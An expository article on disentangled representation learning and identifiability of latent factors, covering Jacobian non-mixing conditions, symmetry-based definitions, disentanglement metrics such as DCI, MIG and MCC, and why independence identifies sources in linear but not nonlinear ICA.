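# Disentangled representation learning and the identifiability of latent factors

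## What does it mean for a code to separate factors instead of mixing them?

In representation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns its own description of the data instead of working directly from pixels, sound samples or characters. This description is a list of numbers called the code. A photograph may hold millions of pixel values, but a few quantities, such as the object's position, size and colour and the direction of the light, can account for most of the difference between one photograph and another. These quantities are called factors of variation. In a disentangled representation, each coordinate of the code follows one factor and does not change when the others do. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, trace the idea back at least to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992 and note that the word "disentangling"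 came into use much later.

Another strand of the field comes from statistics and concerns identifiability, or whether the data determine the factors when nobody has recorded them. Identifiability is different from disentanglement, though the two are easily confused. A network can learn a disentangled code by luck even when the data don't determine the factors, and a theorem can guarantee recovery of the factors in a form that still mixes them in every coordinate.

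### The model and the non-mixing requirement

The usual starting point is a vector of factors z = (z_1, …, z_n) and an unknown mixing function f that turns them into an observation, x = f(z). Most theorems assume that f is invertible on the observations it can produce, so no two settings of the factors give the same image. Real images can break this assumption. If a picture shows two identical balls, swapping them changes z but not x. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) credit this case to earlier work and exclude it from their theory.

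An encoder r is a learned map from observations to codes. The composite map h(z) = r(f(z)) takes the true factors directly to the learned code, so we can use it to study what the encoder does to the factors without considering the image in between. Each coordinate of h is one axis of the code.

A set of images shows a single disc on a grey background, and the images differ only in the disc's size s and hue c. Hue varies over a range from red to blue, so one number is enough to describe it. The pixels mix the two factors, because a pixel near the rim changes when the disc grows and again when its colour shifts. Suppose that two encoders have both learned these images well.

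- The straight code is h(s, c) = (s, c).
- The turned code is h(s, c) = ((s + c)/√2, (c − s)/√2), which is the straight code seen on axes turned by 45 degrees.

A disc with size s = 3 and hue c = 1 has the straight code (3, 1) and the turned code (2.83, −1.41). If the disc grows to s = 4 and keeps its hue, the straight code becomes (4, 1), which changes only one axis, while the turned code becomes (3.54, −2.12), which changes both. The turned code still contains all the information about the disc, because its first value minus its second, divided by √2, equals the size, and their sum divided by √2 equals the hue.

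The Jacobian of h, its matrix of partial derivatives, makes the contrast exact. The entry in row i and column j is ∂h_i/∂z_j, the rate at which axis i moves when factor j changes. The rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the straight code, and (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) for the turned code. The non-mixing requirement is that each row has at most one non-zero entry, and that this entry stays in the same column at every z. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* that, for a continuously differentiable map on the whole of n-dimensional space, an entry of the Jacobian is zero everywhere exactly when the corresponding output does not depend on the corresponding input.

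A code can avoid mixing factors by carrying no information about them. For example, an encoder that outputs the number 7 for every image has a Jacobian of all zeros. So a disentangled code must also keep the information about the factors. If the code has as many axes as there are factors and the encoder's Jacobian is invertible, then one non-zero entry per row implies one per column, so each factor has its own axis.

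It is sometimes useful for a code to have more axes than there are factors. If hue covers the full colour circle, a single axis would put red at both ends, and some nearly identical reds would have codes far apart. The code (s, cos c, sin c) avoids this by using two axes for hue. Each row of its Jacobian has at most one non-zero entry, so it still meets the non-mixing requirement.

The words "in the same column at every z" rule out codes in which an axis encodes different factors in different parts of the data. In their paper on additive decoders, Lachapelle and colleagues call a code locally disentangled if its Jacobian has the right pattern at each point, and disentangled only if each axis depends on the same factor over the whole range of the data. Suppose a dataset contains only small reddish discs and large bluish ones. An encoder could put size on axis one for the small discs and hue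 on axis one for the large discs, and still be locally disentangled. This switch is impossible if the Jacobian is continuous and invertible over a connected range of factors, and *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) uses this fact in its proofs to get from local to global disentanglement.

Problems can remain even when the range of the factors is connected. Suppose small discs come in all hues but large discs come only in reds and blues. An axis can have zero derivative with respect to hue everywhere and still assign different numbers to a large red disc and a large blue disc of equal size, because no chain of images in the data connects them by changing hue alone. To reach the global property, Lachapelle and colleagues add assumptions about both the decoder and the range of the factors. In their experiments, a disconnected range lowered the measured recovery.

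### Separating factors and keeping them

The goal of separating factors is older than the Jacobian condition. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, describe how light sources, shapes and materials interact to produce an image, so that a shadow across an object can look like an edge where there is none. They wanted a code that separates these sources, and they distinguished this from learning invariant features, which are insensitive to whatever the current task does not need. Invariance to hue helps with naming shapes, but it discards the hue, so the same code cannot later be used to sort the discs by colour. Since one often cannot tell in advance which variations will matter, and one code may serve several tasks, they concluded that it is safest to separate as many factors as possible and discard very little of the information in the data.

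They listed ten general priors but gave no formula for separation. These priors are assumptions about the world that are not specific to any one task and might help a learner find the factors. They are now called inductive biases, meaning assumptions or design choices that make a method prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Four of the ten relate most directly to factors.

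- *Sparsity.* Only a small fraction of the possible factors is relevant to any given observation, so most features should sit at zero or fail to react to small changes in the input.
- *Temporal coherence.* Consecutive observations tend to share the same categorical content, and different factors change at different speeds.
- *Factors shared across tasks.* Many tasks draw on overlapping subsets of one pool of factors, so that what a system learns for one task helps with another.
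- *Simple dependencies.* In a good high-level code the factors relate to one another in simple, typically linear ways, as in many laws of physics.

The others are smoothness, several explanatory factors, a hierarchy among them, a link between the structure of the inputs and the labels to be predicted, concentration of the data near low-dimensional surfaces, and natural clustering.

Only some of these priors help choose between the straight code and the turned one. In a film where the disc grows from frame to frame and seldom changes colour, only one axis of the straight code changes at most steps, while both axes of the turned code change. A preference for few changes at a time therefore favours the straight code. A preference for linear dependencies does not, because a linear relation stays linear when the axes are turned. Smoothness does not distinguish the two codes either. Bengio and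 colleagues left open how to convert the goal into a training objective, and even whether anything is needed beyond maximising likelihood under a good model. They also recognised the similarity to independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers statistically independent sources from their mixtures, but doubted that a linear mixture could describe complex data.

Bengio (2013) came closer to a definition in *Deep Learning of Representations*. He suggested that the underlying factors may be the things one can control separately, by setting up a way to change one without changing the others. He described a disentangling code as one from which a simple map, such as a linear one, can predict the factors, ideally using only a few elements of the code.

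This requirement is weaker than one axis per factor. The turned code meets it, since size is a weighted difference of its two axes, and using both axes hardly violates the preference for few elements when there are only two. The preference matters more in larger codes. If a thousand factors sit on a thousand axes, a random rotation leaves each factor a linear function of the code, but one that needs nearly all thousand axes. Bengio wanted few elements so that a learner with a new task involving one or two factors could quickly find the relevant coordinates. In one respect, though, linear readability is stricter than non-mixing, because a code whose first axis holds the exponential of size mixes no factors, yet no linear map recovers size from it exactly.

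He had only modest evidence. He cited networks trained on unlabelled Amazon reviews in which some units responded to the type of product and others to whether the customer was pleased, though the separation was never perfect.

Much of the later work on learning such codes uses the variational autoencoder, or VAE. An ordinary autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses x into a code and a decoder that rebuilds x from it. In a VAE, as Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, explain, the encoder outputs a distribution q(z | x) over codes instead of a single point, and the decoder works from a random draw. (Here z is the model's own code, which may or may not match the true factors.) Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

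log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term penalises the encoder's distribution for straying from a fixed prior p(z), commonly a Gaussian with independent coordinates of equal variance. Rotating such a Gaussian by 45 degrees leaves it unchanged, so the prior alone does not favour the straight code.

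### A definition through symmetry

Higgins and colleagues proposed a formal version of Bengio's remark about separate control. They observed that the field had no agreed definition of separation, partly because nobody could say what the factors were outside toy datasets, and they proposed to define it through transformations of the world. They use "symmetry" to mean a transformation that changes some aspect of the world and leaves other properties alone. For example, an apple is still an apple after it is moved. Their running example is a small grid with one object that can step left, right, up or down and reappears at the opposite edge when it leaves the grid. The object's color can also step around a circle of hues.

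These transformations form a group G, a set closed under composition in which every transformation has an inverse. In the example, G splits into a direct product, G = G_x × G_y × G_c, with one subgroup each for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour. A code h is disentangled with respect to such a split if three conditions hold.

1. The group acts on codes as well as on states of the world.
2. The two actions match: h(g·z) = g·h(z) for every transformation g. Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding first and then changing the code.
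3. The code space breaks up into subspaces Z_1, …, Z_n such that the subgroup G_i affects only Z_i and leaves all the others fixed.

A subspace may have any number of dimensions. If the group also acts on the code by linear maps, the code is a linear disentangled representation. For a grid with N positions each way and N hues, they give the example (e^{2πix/N}, e^{2πiy/N}, e^{2πic/N}), where x and y are the position and c is the hue. This code has three complex numbers, or six real ones, and each step in the world rotates one pair of the real numbers by the angle 2π/N. The colour circle above used a cosine and a sine for the same reason. But when they trained a VAE variant on images of such a world, the model learned an approximately disentangled code in which steps became shifts along three separate axes and the wrap-around at the edges disappeared.

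On this definition, no code can disentangle three-dimensional rotations into separate turns about the x, y and z axes. A quarter turn about x followed by one about y gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order, so the rotation group is not a direct product of the three subgroups. All three turns therefore belong in one subspace, though that subspace can still be separate from colour. The Jacobian condition allows the three angles to be treated as separate factors because it takes the list of factors as given.

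The definition takes the split of the group as given, but one group may split in several ways. For example, the pair "move right one step" and "shift the hue one step" generates the same transformations as the pair "move right and shift the hue together" and "shift the hue one step". A code that follows the blended pair satisfies all three conditions for that split. Higgins and colleagues call splits that mix colour and position "clearly not desirable", and hope that an agent acting in the world could discover the natural one. The follow-up paper *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) makes a stronger claim in its title.

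When the disc grows, its turned code moves along the diagonal direction (1, −1), and when its hue changes, the code moves along (1, 1). If changes of size and changes of hue are the two subgroups, as position and size are in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022), then each diagonal is a subspace with its own subgroup. Under the paper's formal account, the subspaces need not line up with the given coordinates, so the turned code counts as disentangled. The paper also endorses the older intuition that a single dimension should encode at most one factor. The two statements are compatible only if one may choose new coordinates along the subspaces afterwards. That freedom doesn't help someone who wants to read meaning off single coordinates of an existing network, because they need to know whether those coordinates already separate the factors.

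In *Desiderata for Representation Learning from Identifiability, Disentanglement, and Group-Structuredness*, Keurti, Reizinger and colleagues (2023) treat semantic separation, recovery of the true factors and group structure as distinct aims, each with shortcomings when pursued alone. Most of the theorems concern recovery of the true factors.

### What the data can settle

Lachapelle and colleagues show the difficulty with a short algebraic argument in the additive-decoder paper. Let v be any invertible map on the factors, and define a rival mixing function f̂ = f ∘ v and rival factors ẑ = v⁻¹(z). Then f̂(ẑ) = f(v(v⁻¹(z))) = f(z), so the rival model produces the same images with the same frequencies. If v is a 45-degree rotation, the rival's factors are blends of size and hue, and no number of disc images can distinguish the rival model from the original. Ruling out such rivals requires restricting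 the models under consideration, by limiting which functions may serve as f, adding structure to the distribution of the factors, or both. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that requiring the factors to be independent is not enough for a general nonlinear f.

Lachapelle and colleagues define identifiability formally in their work on mechanism sparsity. Two models are observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution over observations. The factors are identifiable up to a relation ~ if any two admissible models that are observationally equivalent are also related by ~. The relation ~ describes which changes to the factors the data cannot rule out. An identifiability theorem thus describes a learner with unlimited data and a perfect fit, and does not establish whether training gets close to such a fit. Its conclusion also depends on the assumptions that define "admissible". One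 of these is that some true f with meaningful factors exists, which Lachapelle and colleagues describe as the very basis for a mathematical definition of disentanglement.

Results differ mainly in how much ambiguity they leave. The table orders the common cases from weakest to strongest recovery and shows codes for the disc that could not be distinguished from the true factors using the data.

| What remains unknown | Form of h(z) | Example for size s and hue c | Does each axis follow one factor? |
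|---|---|---|---|
| Any smooth invertible map | v(z) | (s + c³, c − s) | No |
| A linear map | Az, with A invertible | ((s + c)/√2, (c − s)/√2) | Not in general |
| A map within each block of factors | each block of the code depends on one block of z | with position (p, q) added: two axes for position, two for size and hue | Only if each block holds one factor |
| Order, and a separate change to each axis | h_i depends on one z_j only | (eᶜ, eˢ) | Yes |
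| Order and scale | each h_i is a multiple of one z_j | (−2c, 3s) | Yes |

A model that meets only the condition in the top row has learned almost nothing about the factors. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, in their setting, two models with the same distribution of observations must be related by a smooth invertible map, and they regard this as a first step towards stronger guarantees.

Linear identifiability, the next row, is a substantial achievement for a nonlinear f, because all the bending that f introduced is gone. But it still permits the turned code. Zhou and Klindt (2026) point out in *Complete or Sparse* that under an arbitrary linear map, individual neurons almost certainly respond to combinations of factors. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and interpretability researchers call it polysemanticity.

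Block recovery suits scenes made of objects. With two balls moving in a plane, it guarantees a separate pair of axes for each ball, but the coordinates for the ball's position remain arbitrary. Neither the block row nor the linear row is strictly stronger than the other. A block result permits any amount of bending inside a block but no mixing across blocks, whereas a linear result permits mixing everywhere but no bending. Block recovery ranks higher here only because it separates some factors from others. In the mechanism-sparsity paper, Lachapelle and colleagues make finer distinctions by drawing a graph of which learned axes remain entangled with which factors. They call disentanglement partial when that graph is neither complete nor a simple reordering.

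Only the bottom two rows guarantee that individual factors don't mix. Proofs of the fourth typically show that the Jacobian of the map between true and learned factors is diagonal once the axes are in the right order. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) takes this approach. The fifth also guarantees that equal steps in a factor such as size are equal steps in the code. Zhou and Klindt obtain this form under additional constraints on a network's activations.

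No stronger row is available without some kind of labels, because whoever wrote down z chose the order of the factors by convention. Even a perfectly recovered code for the discs has two unnamed axes, so somebody has to vary them and look at the images to learn which one is size.

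## How is separation measured?

For years, researchers usually judged a whole code by varying its axes and looking at the resulting pictures. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) noted that this was still the standard test and proposed numerical scores to replace it. Their scores, like most others, need data with recorded factors, usually synthetic images for which the experimenter chose factors such as size and hue. The encoder turns each image into a code, and the score compares the codes with the recorded factors.

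### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

The scores measure three different properties.

- *Modularity*: each axis follows at most one factor. This is the non-mixing requirement.
- *Compactness*: each factor sits on only one axis.
- *Explicitness*: the factors can be read out from the code.

These names come from Ridgeway and Mozer's *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018). Eastwood and Williams call nearly the same three properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.

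The colour-circle code (s, cos c, sin c) is modular but not compact, because hue takes up two axes. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a minor fault and argues that modularity matters more in practice, since factors such as a speaker's voice or the lighting of a scene rarely fit on a single axis.

A code can also be compact without being modular. Suppose the discs come in ten sizes s and ten hues c, both numbered 0 to 9, and an encoder puts 10s + c on its first axis and a constant on its second. A disc with size 3 and hue 1 gets the value 31 on the first axis. This code is compact because each factor is on only one axis, but it isn't modular because both factors are on the same axis. Modularity does imply compactness if there are as many axes as factors and the code represents every factor.

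Ridgeway and Mozer tested the β-VAE, a VAE that multiplies the KL term by a number β, on images of small cartoon figures. As β increased, modularity improved but explicitness worsened. For this reason they, like Eastwood and Williams, report the properties separately instead of combining them into one number.

### Four common scores

**DCI** is the set of three scores that Eastwood and Williams proposed, named after their terms for the properties. One first trains a regressor, or probe, for each factor to predict it from the whole code. The fitted probe supplies a number R_ij for the importance of axis i in predicting factor j. If the probe is a lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, R_ij is the absolute value of the weight. If it is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, R_ij is the share of the splits that use axis i. Dividing each row of R by its sum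 gives proportions P_ij, and with K factors the disentanglement of axis i is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij.

An axis scores 1 for disentanglement if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score weights each axis by its share of the total importance, so unused axes hardly count. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns of the importance matrix, and informativeness is the probe's prediction error.

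A DCI score depends on the probe used to compute it. Eastwood and Williams trained several models on images of a teapot that varied in two angles and three colour values. The code of an ordinary VAE scored 0.67 for disentanglement with a lasso and 0.86 with a random forest. DCI scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same kind of probe.

**The mutual information gap**, or MIG, needs no probe. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The gap for each factor is the difference between its highest and second-highest mutual information with any single axis, divided by the factor's entropy, or total uncertainty. The score is the average over factors. Researchers usually sort continuous values into bins, and Carbonneau and colleagues found that the choice of bins affects the result.

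**The mean correlation coefficient**, or MCC, pairs each factor with a different axis, choosing the pairing π that gives the highest average absolute correlation:

MCC = (1/n) max_π Σ_i |Corr(z_i, h_π(i))|.

Pearson correlation measures linear association. Spearman correlation uses ranks, so it is unaffected if an axis is a nonlinear but strictly increasing function of its factor.

**Linear R²** is the share of the variance of each factor that a linear regression on the whole code explains, averaged over factors.

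MCC is the most common metric in the literature on recovering true factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) found 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA in major conferences and journals between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

### The turned code under each score

Suppose size s and hue c are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the code rotates them by 45 degrees to give ((s + c)/√2, (c − s)/√2). A linear map recovers both factors exactly from this code, so linear R² is 1.0. The correlation between each factor and each axis has absolute value 1/√2, or about 0.71, so either pairing gives an MCC of 0.71. For DCI, the linear probe puts equal absolute weight on both axes for both factors, so every P_ij is 0.5 and the disentanglement score is 1 + log₂ 0.5 = 0.

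The table adds two more codes and assumes Gaussian factors, unlimited data, Pearson correlation and a linear probe for DCI.

| Code | Does an axis mix factors? | Linear R² | MCC | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, (s, c) | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Turned by 20 degrees | Yes | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | Yes | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Cubed, (s³, c³) | No | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

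Linear R² is the same for the first three codes because it measures recovery up to a linear map, which permits mixing. It is lower for the cubed code, even though that code doesn't mix the factors. MCC falls with mixing, but only slightly when the rotation is small. At an MCC of 0.94, each axis still carries a visible share of the other factor, though a reader might take the score to mean that the axes are almost clean. With two independent factors of equal variance, no rotation can bring MCC below 0.71, so its useful range is narrow. The cubed code also scores lower on Pearson MCC than the code rotated by 20 degrees. Spearman MCC corrects this, and the cubed code scores 1.

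The mutual information gap is 0 for the 45-degree code, since both axes are equally informative about size. But the packed code gets a perfect 1, because all the information about each factor is on one axis and none is on the other. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (Do and Tran, 2019) points out that a high gap shows that some axis captures the factor, but that axis may capture other factors too. The paper proposes a variant with an added term for the other information on the best axis. The gap can also be 0 for a perfectly modular code, such as one that stores every factor twice.

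*Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) explains that another family of scores requires interventions. In the earliest one, the experimenter holds one factor fixed, varies the others, and trains a classifier to tell from the codes which factor stayed fixed. Carbonneau and colleagues tried this on a code with eight axes, each an equal blend of two neighbouring factors. The code scored a perfect 1 because the classifier could recognise each factor by its own pair of axes.

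There is some disagreement about whether the rotated code deserves a 0. That score is right for someone who wants to interpret single axes, but Carbonneau and colleagues argue that rotating a disentangled code leaves its factors independent, and that a good metric should evaluate the code from the right "point-of-view". Eastwood and Williams considered using the true factors to find the best rotation before scoring, but decided against it because the models they wanted to evaluate would not have the true factors at test time. They also warned that no method can determine the rotation if the data depend on the factors only through a combination with a spherically symmetric distribution, and that their disentanglement and completeness scores are not valid in that case.

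### When the factors depend on each other

The table is based on independent factors, but real factors are often correlated. Strawberries are usually red and bananas are not, so even a perfect axis for fruit type contains information about colour. A score that counts any such information as mixing will be lower for this axis.

Almudévar, Ortega and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Measuring Disentanglement for non-Independent Factors of Variation*, tested how dependence between factors affects disentanglement scores. They built a code from three factors, y_1, y_2 and y_3, with the cosine of each factor on its own axis and noise on a fourth. The factors stayed within a range where the cosine never repeats, so each factor's axis determined it exactly. In one version the factors were independent, and in the other y_3 was the average of y_1 and y_2. The code was the same function of the factors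 in both versions, but in the second its DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.99 to 0.10, completeness from 0.99 to 0.28, and the mutual information gap from 0.83 to 0.64. When any factor can be calculated from the other two, a probe can use several combinations of axes to predict it, and the importances it assigns to the axes no longer show which axis follows which factor.

An intervention-based score had the opposite problem. It gave 1.0 to this code, but also to two others that had dependent factors and some axes that mixed them.

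This is an extreme case, because y_3 cannot vary independently. A second experiment used ordinary statistical dependence. Its data were handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and the colours of the digit and the background each took one value 80 per cent of the time for some digits and 20 per cent for others. Almudévar and colleagues trained a VAE to represent the digit and the two colours on one axis each. Linear classifiers using those single axes identified the digit with 99 per cent accuracy and both colours with 100 per cent, yet the existing compactness scores were far below their maximum.

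They fix this by changing the definition. Axis h_j is modular with respect to y_i if, once y_i is known, the other factors provide no further information about h_j, so I(h_j; the other factors | y_i) = 0. The fruit axis meets this definition because, once the fruit is known, the colour provides no further information about the axis. To measure modularity, they train one regressor to predict the axis from y_i alone and another to predict it from all the factors, then compare the predictions. The cosine code scores above 0.99 on this measure in both versions. However, the measure is lenient, since a code whose third axis blended y_1 and y_2 in a ratio of three to one still scored 0.90.

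### What Joshi and colleagues found

Joshi and colleagues tested the metrics on codes they made by applying a known transformation to sampled factors, without training an encoder, so any error had to come from the metric or the sample. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 samples. They checked whether a score changes with the correlation between factors, whether it reflects missing factors, whether extra axes distort it, and whether it is near zero for noise. None of the metrics passed all four tests.

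*Correlated factors.* Suppose the two axes are s + εc and εs + c, where ε is between 0 and 1, and the factors have correlation ρ. Their derivation gives

MCC = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

If a latent variable encodes size + ε · hue, with both factors scaled to unit variance, its correlation with size depends on the correlation ρ between the factors. For ε = 0.5, it rises from 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated to 0.99 at ρ = 0.9, though the code is equally mixed in both cases. This happens because any positive blend of size and hue is close to both when the two nearly coincide. In the simulations, codes that mixed factors reached scores of up to 0.97.

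Correlation between factors can raise or lower MCC, depending on the mixing. Joshi and colleagues state as a general result that MCC approaches 1 at extreme correlations, but the 45-degree code is an exception. For that code, the same kind of calculation gives a drop from 0.71 to 0.60 at ρ = 0.9 and towards 0.5 beyond that, because the difference between two nearly equal factors correlates weakly with either.

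DCI disentanglement was close to zero even for moderately mixed codes. Joshi and colleagues call this a false negative because the codes keep all the information. The low score is fair as a measure of modularity but would be misleading as a measure of linear recovery. Linear R² was stable under correlation.

*Missing factors.* MCC averages only over matched pairs, so it was 1.0 for a code that kept one factor out of ten. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors lost. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the DCI scores for disentanglement and completeness both approach 1 when the code represents some factors cleanly and omits the rest. In their simulation with finite samples, however, disentanglement declined as factors were dropped.

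A code loses no information by omitting a factor that can be computed from the factors it includes. In an electrical circuit, for example, voltage equals current times resistance, so a code that includes current and resistance does not need voltage. R² and DCI could detect a redundant factor that depended on only one other factor, but no metric detected one that depended on two.

When codes had more axes than factors, DCI disentanglement scores became too high for linear mixtures, rising from about 0.42 with 1.5 axes per factor to about 0.80 with ten. MCC became too low for codes that spread each factor over several axes of its own, falling from about 0.85 with two axes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the factors remained fully recoverable. R² dropped sharply when the extra axes were nonlinear functions of several factors.

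A code unrelated to the factors should score about zero, and on R² it did. But MCC uses the best pairing of axes with factors, and with many axes and few samples, some axes will correlate with a factor by chance. Pure noise scored 0.83 on MCC with half as many axes as samples, and about 0.95 with equal numbers. Joshi and colleagues recommend distrusting MCC whenever the number of axes exceeds a tenth of the number of samples, and always reporting the score of a random code for comparison.

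These noise figures don't carry over directly to large networks, because the values Joshi and colleagues list beside the measured scores are for a code of about ten axes. Their approximate lower bound for noise is √(2 log m / n) for m axes and n samples. With 4,096 axes, the width they cite for a language model, and 400 samples, the bound is about 0.20, even though there are ten times as many axes as samples. Noise at that level is still enough to make a weak result look like partial recovery, so the random baseline remains useful.

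Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, DCI and R² all reliable when the factors are independent, the number of axes matches the number of factors, and samples are plentiful. For correlated factors they recommend R², but R² does not distinguish a rotated code from one whose axes align with the factors.

### Choosing a metric and finding the true factors

The choice of metric can change which model looks best. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 β-VAEs with different settings on each of two image datasets and ranked them by each metric. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of metrics ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. A study of 12,000 models found that agreement between metrics depended on the dataset.

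All these scores also require the values of the true factors, which unlabelled images don't supply. Human annotations or the outputs of a separately trained classifier can stand in for them, but then the score measures agreement with that substitute. The score also covers only the recorded factors. If nobody recorded the direction of the light, an axis that blends size with light direction can get a perfect DCI disentanglement score. Do and Tran similarly objected that DCI suits toy datasets in which the recorded factors account for everything in the data.

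Other scores need no labels. They measure whether each axis carries information about the image that the other axes lack. This captures informativeness and separability, but not whether an axis matches a factor that people would name. Rotating independent Gaussian factors with equal variance leaves their distribution unchanged, so a score based only on the information in the axes and their independence cannot distinguish the rotated code from the original.

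## Why does independence identify factors in linear mixtures but not in nonlinear ones?

Many methods for recovering factors without labels assume that the factors are statistically independent, so that a disc's size gives no information about its hue. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that this assumption is almost enough to identify the factors when the mixing function f is linear. If f can be any invertible function, however, the assumption rules out very few of the alternative sets of factors, as Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999.

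### Linear mixtures

Linear ICA assumes that x = Az + μ, where A is an unknown matrix, μ is an unknown constant vector, and the components of z, called sources, are independent. In a standard example, several microphones at a party each record a different weighted sum of the guests' voices. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) collects the theory and its proofs.

Doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged. So does reordering the sources along with their columns, or moving a constant from a source into μ. A learner can therefore at best recover the sources up to order, scale, sign and offset.

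Suppose there are as many observed coordinates as sources, and A is invertible. The usual first step is whitening, which subtracts the mean and multiplies the data by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Since the scale of a source is arbitrary, we can give the sources variance 1 as well. If A' is the matrix that turns the sources into the whitened data, the covariance of those data is A'A'ᵀ = I. So A' is orthogonal, that is, a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. With k sources, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from k² to k(k − 1)/2, which for two sources leaves a single angle.

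Correlations cannot determine this angle, because white data stay white under any rotation. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose size s and hue c are independent and uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives each a variance of 1. On a scatter plot, they fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (s + c)/√2 and (c − s)/√2, which fill a diamond. The first coordinate reaches its maximum of 2.45 only when s and c are both at their maximum, and then the second must be 0. When the first is 0, the second can be anywhere between −2.45 and 2.45. The new coordinates are therefore dependent, even though they are uncorrelated.

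Excess kurtosis gives a simple way to find the correct angle. It is the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, measured in standard deviations, minus 3. It equals 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. If independent sources with variance 1 have excess kurtoses κ_i, a mixture with weights w_i has excess kurtosis Σ w_i⁴ κ_i, provided the squared weights add up to 1. A 45-degree turn makes both weights 1/√2, so the mixture of two uniform sources has excess kurtosis 2 × ¼ × (−1.2) = −0.6. The mixture is closer to a Gaussian than either source, as expected from the central limit theorem. An algorithm can therefore turn the whitened data until the excess kurtosis along an axis is as far from 0 as possible.

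The table shows the excess kurtosis of the first axis after turns of three sizes.

| Two independent sources | No turn | 20 degrees | 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both uniform | −1.20 | −0.95 | −0.60 |
| First uniform, second Gaussian | −1.20 | −0.94 | −0.30 |
| Both Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both three-valued | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two Gaussian sources, no other statistic would do better than kurtosis, because rotating the sources leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A single Gaussian source is not a problem, because the algorithm can find the uniform source, and the remaining axis must be the Gaussian one.

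The last row shows that kurtosis can fail where independence still works. Each source there takes the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Forré uses this kind of distribution to show that a variable can have zero excess kurtosis without being Gaussian. Kurtosis is 0 at every angle, so it cannot be used to locate the sources. But after a 45-degree turn, the first axis again reaches its maximum only when the second is 0, so the turned axes are dependent. The theorem therefore requires non-Gaussian sources, which is a weaker condition than non-zero kurtosis.

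Comon's theorem applies to independent, non-constant sources. If at most one is Gaussian, any invertible linear map of the data that yields independent components recovers the sources up to order, scale, sign and offset.

For two sources with variance 1, the proof is short. It uses the characteristic function φ(t) = E[exp(itz)], which determines the distribution of z. For independent variables, the joint characteristic function is the product of the individual ones, so the logarithms add. Let ψ_1 and ψ_2 be the logarithms for the two sources near t = 0, and turn the sources by an angle θ:

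y_1 = z_1 cos θ + z_2 sin θ,  y_2 = −z_1 sin θ + z_2 cos θ.

The logarithm of the joint characteristic function of y_1 and y_2 at the point (t_1, t_2) is

ψ_1(u) + ψ_2(v), with u = t_1 cos θ − t_2 sin θ and v = t_1 sin θ + t_2 cos θ.

If y_1 and y_2 are also independent, the same quantity is a function of t_1 plus a function of t_2. Its derivative with respect to t_1 and then t_2 must be zero, which gives

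sin θ cos θ (ψ_2''(v) − ψ_1''(u)) = 0.

Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, ψ_1''(u) equals ψ_2''(v) for all small u and v. Since u and v can vary separately, both second derivatives are constant, and ψ_1 and ψ_2 are quadratic near zero. By a theorem that Józef Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939, only Gaussian variables have this property. So a rotation that mixes the sources can keep them independent only if both are Gaussian. Forré proves the general case, using finite differences instead of derivatives.

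Forré shows that the sources remain identifiable even with Gaussian noise on the observations, if A has full column rank and no source contains an independent Gaussian component. Uniform sources meet the second condition because a bounded variable cannot have such a component.

### Independent codes for any data

After whitening, a linear learner has only rotations and reflections to choose from. A learner that can also bend the axes has many more ways to make them independent. Georges Darmois described one in 1951 that works for any data with a density. For two coordinates, the code is

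y_1 = P(X_1 ≤ x_1),  y_2 = P(X_2 ≤ x_2 | X_1 = x_1).

The first axis is the share of the data whose first coordinate is no larger than x_1. This is the cumulative distribution function of X_1, and applying a continuous variable's own distribution function to it always makes it uniform between 0 and 1. The second axis is the share of the points with first coordinate x_1 whose second coordinate is no larger than x_2. It is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever x_1 is, so it is independent of the first axis. Further coordinates are handled the same way, with each conditioned on all the earlier ones.

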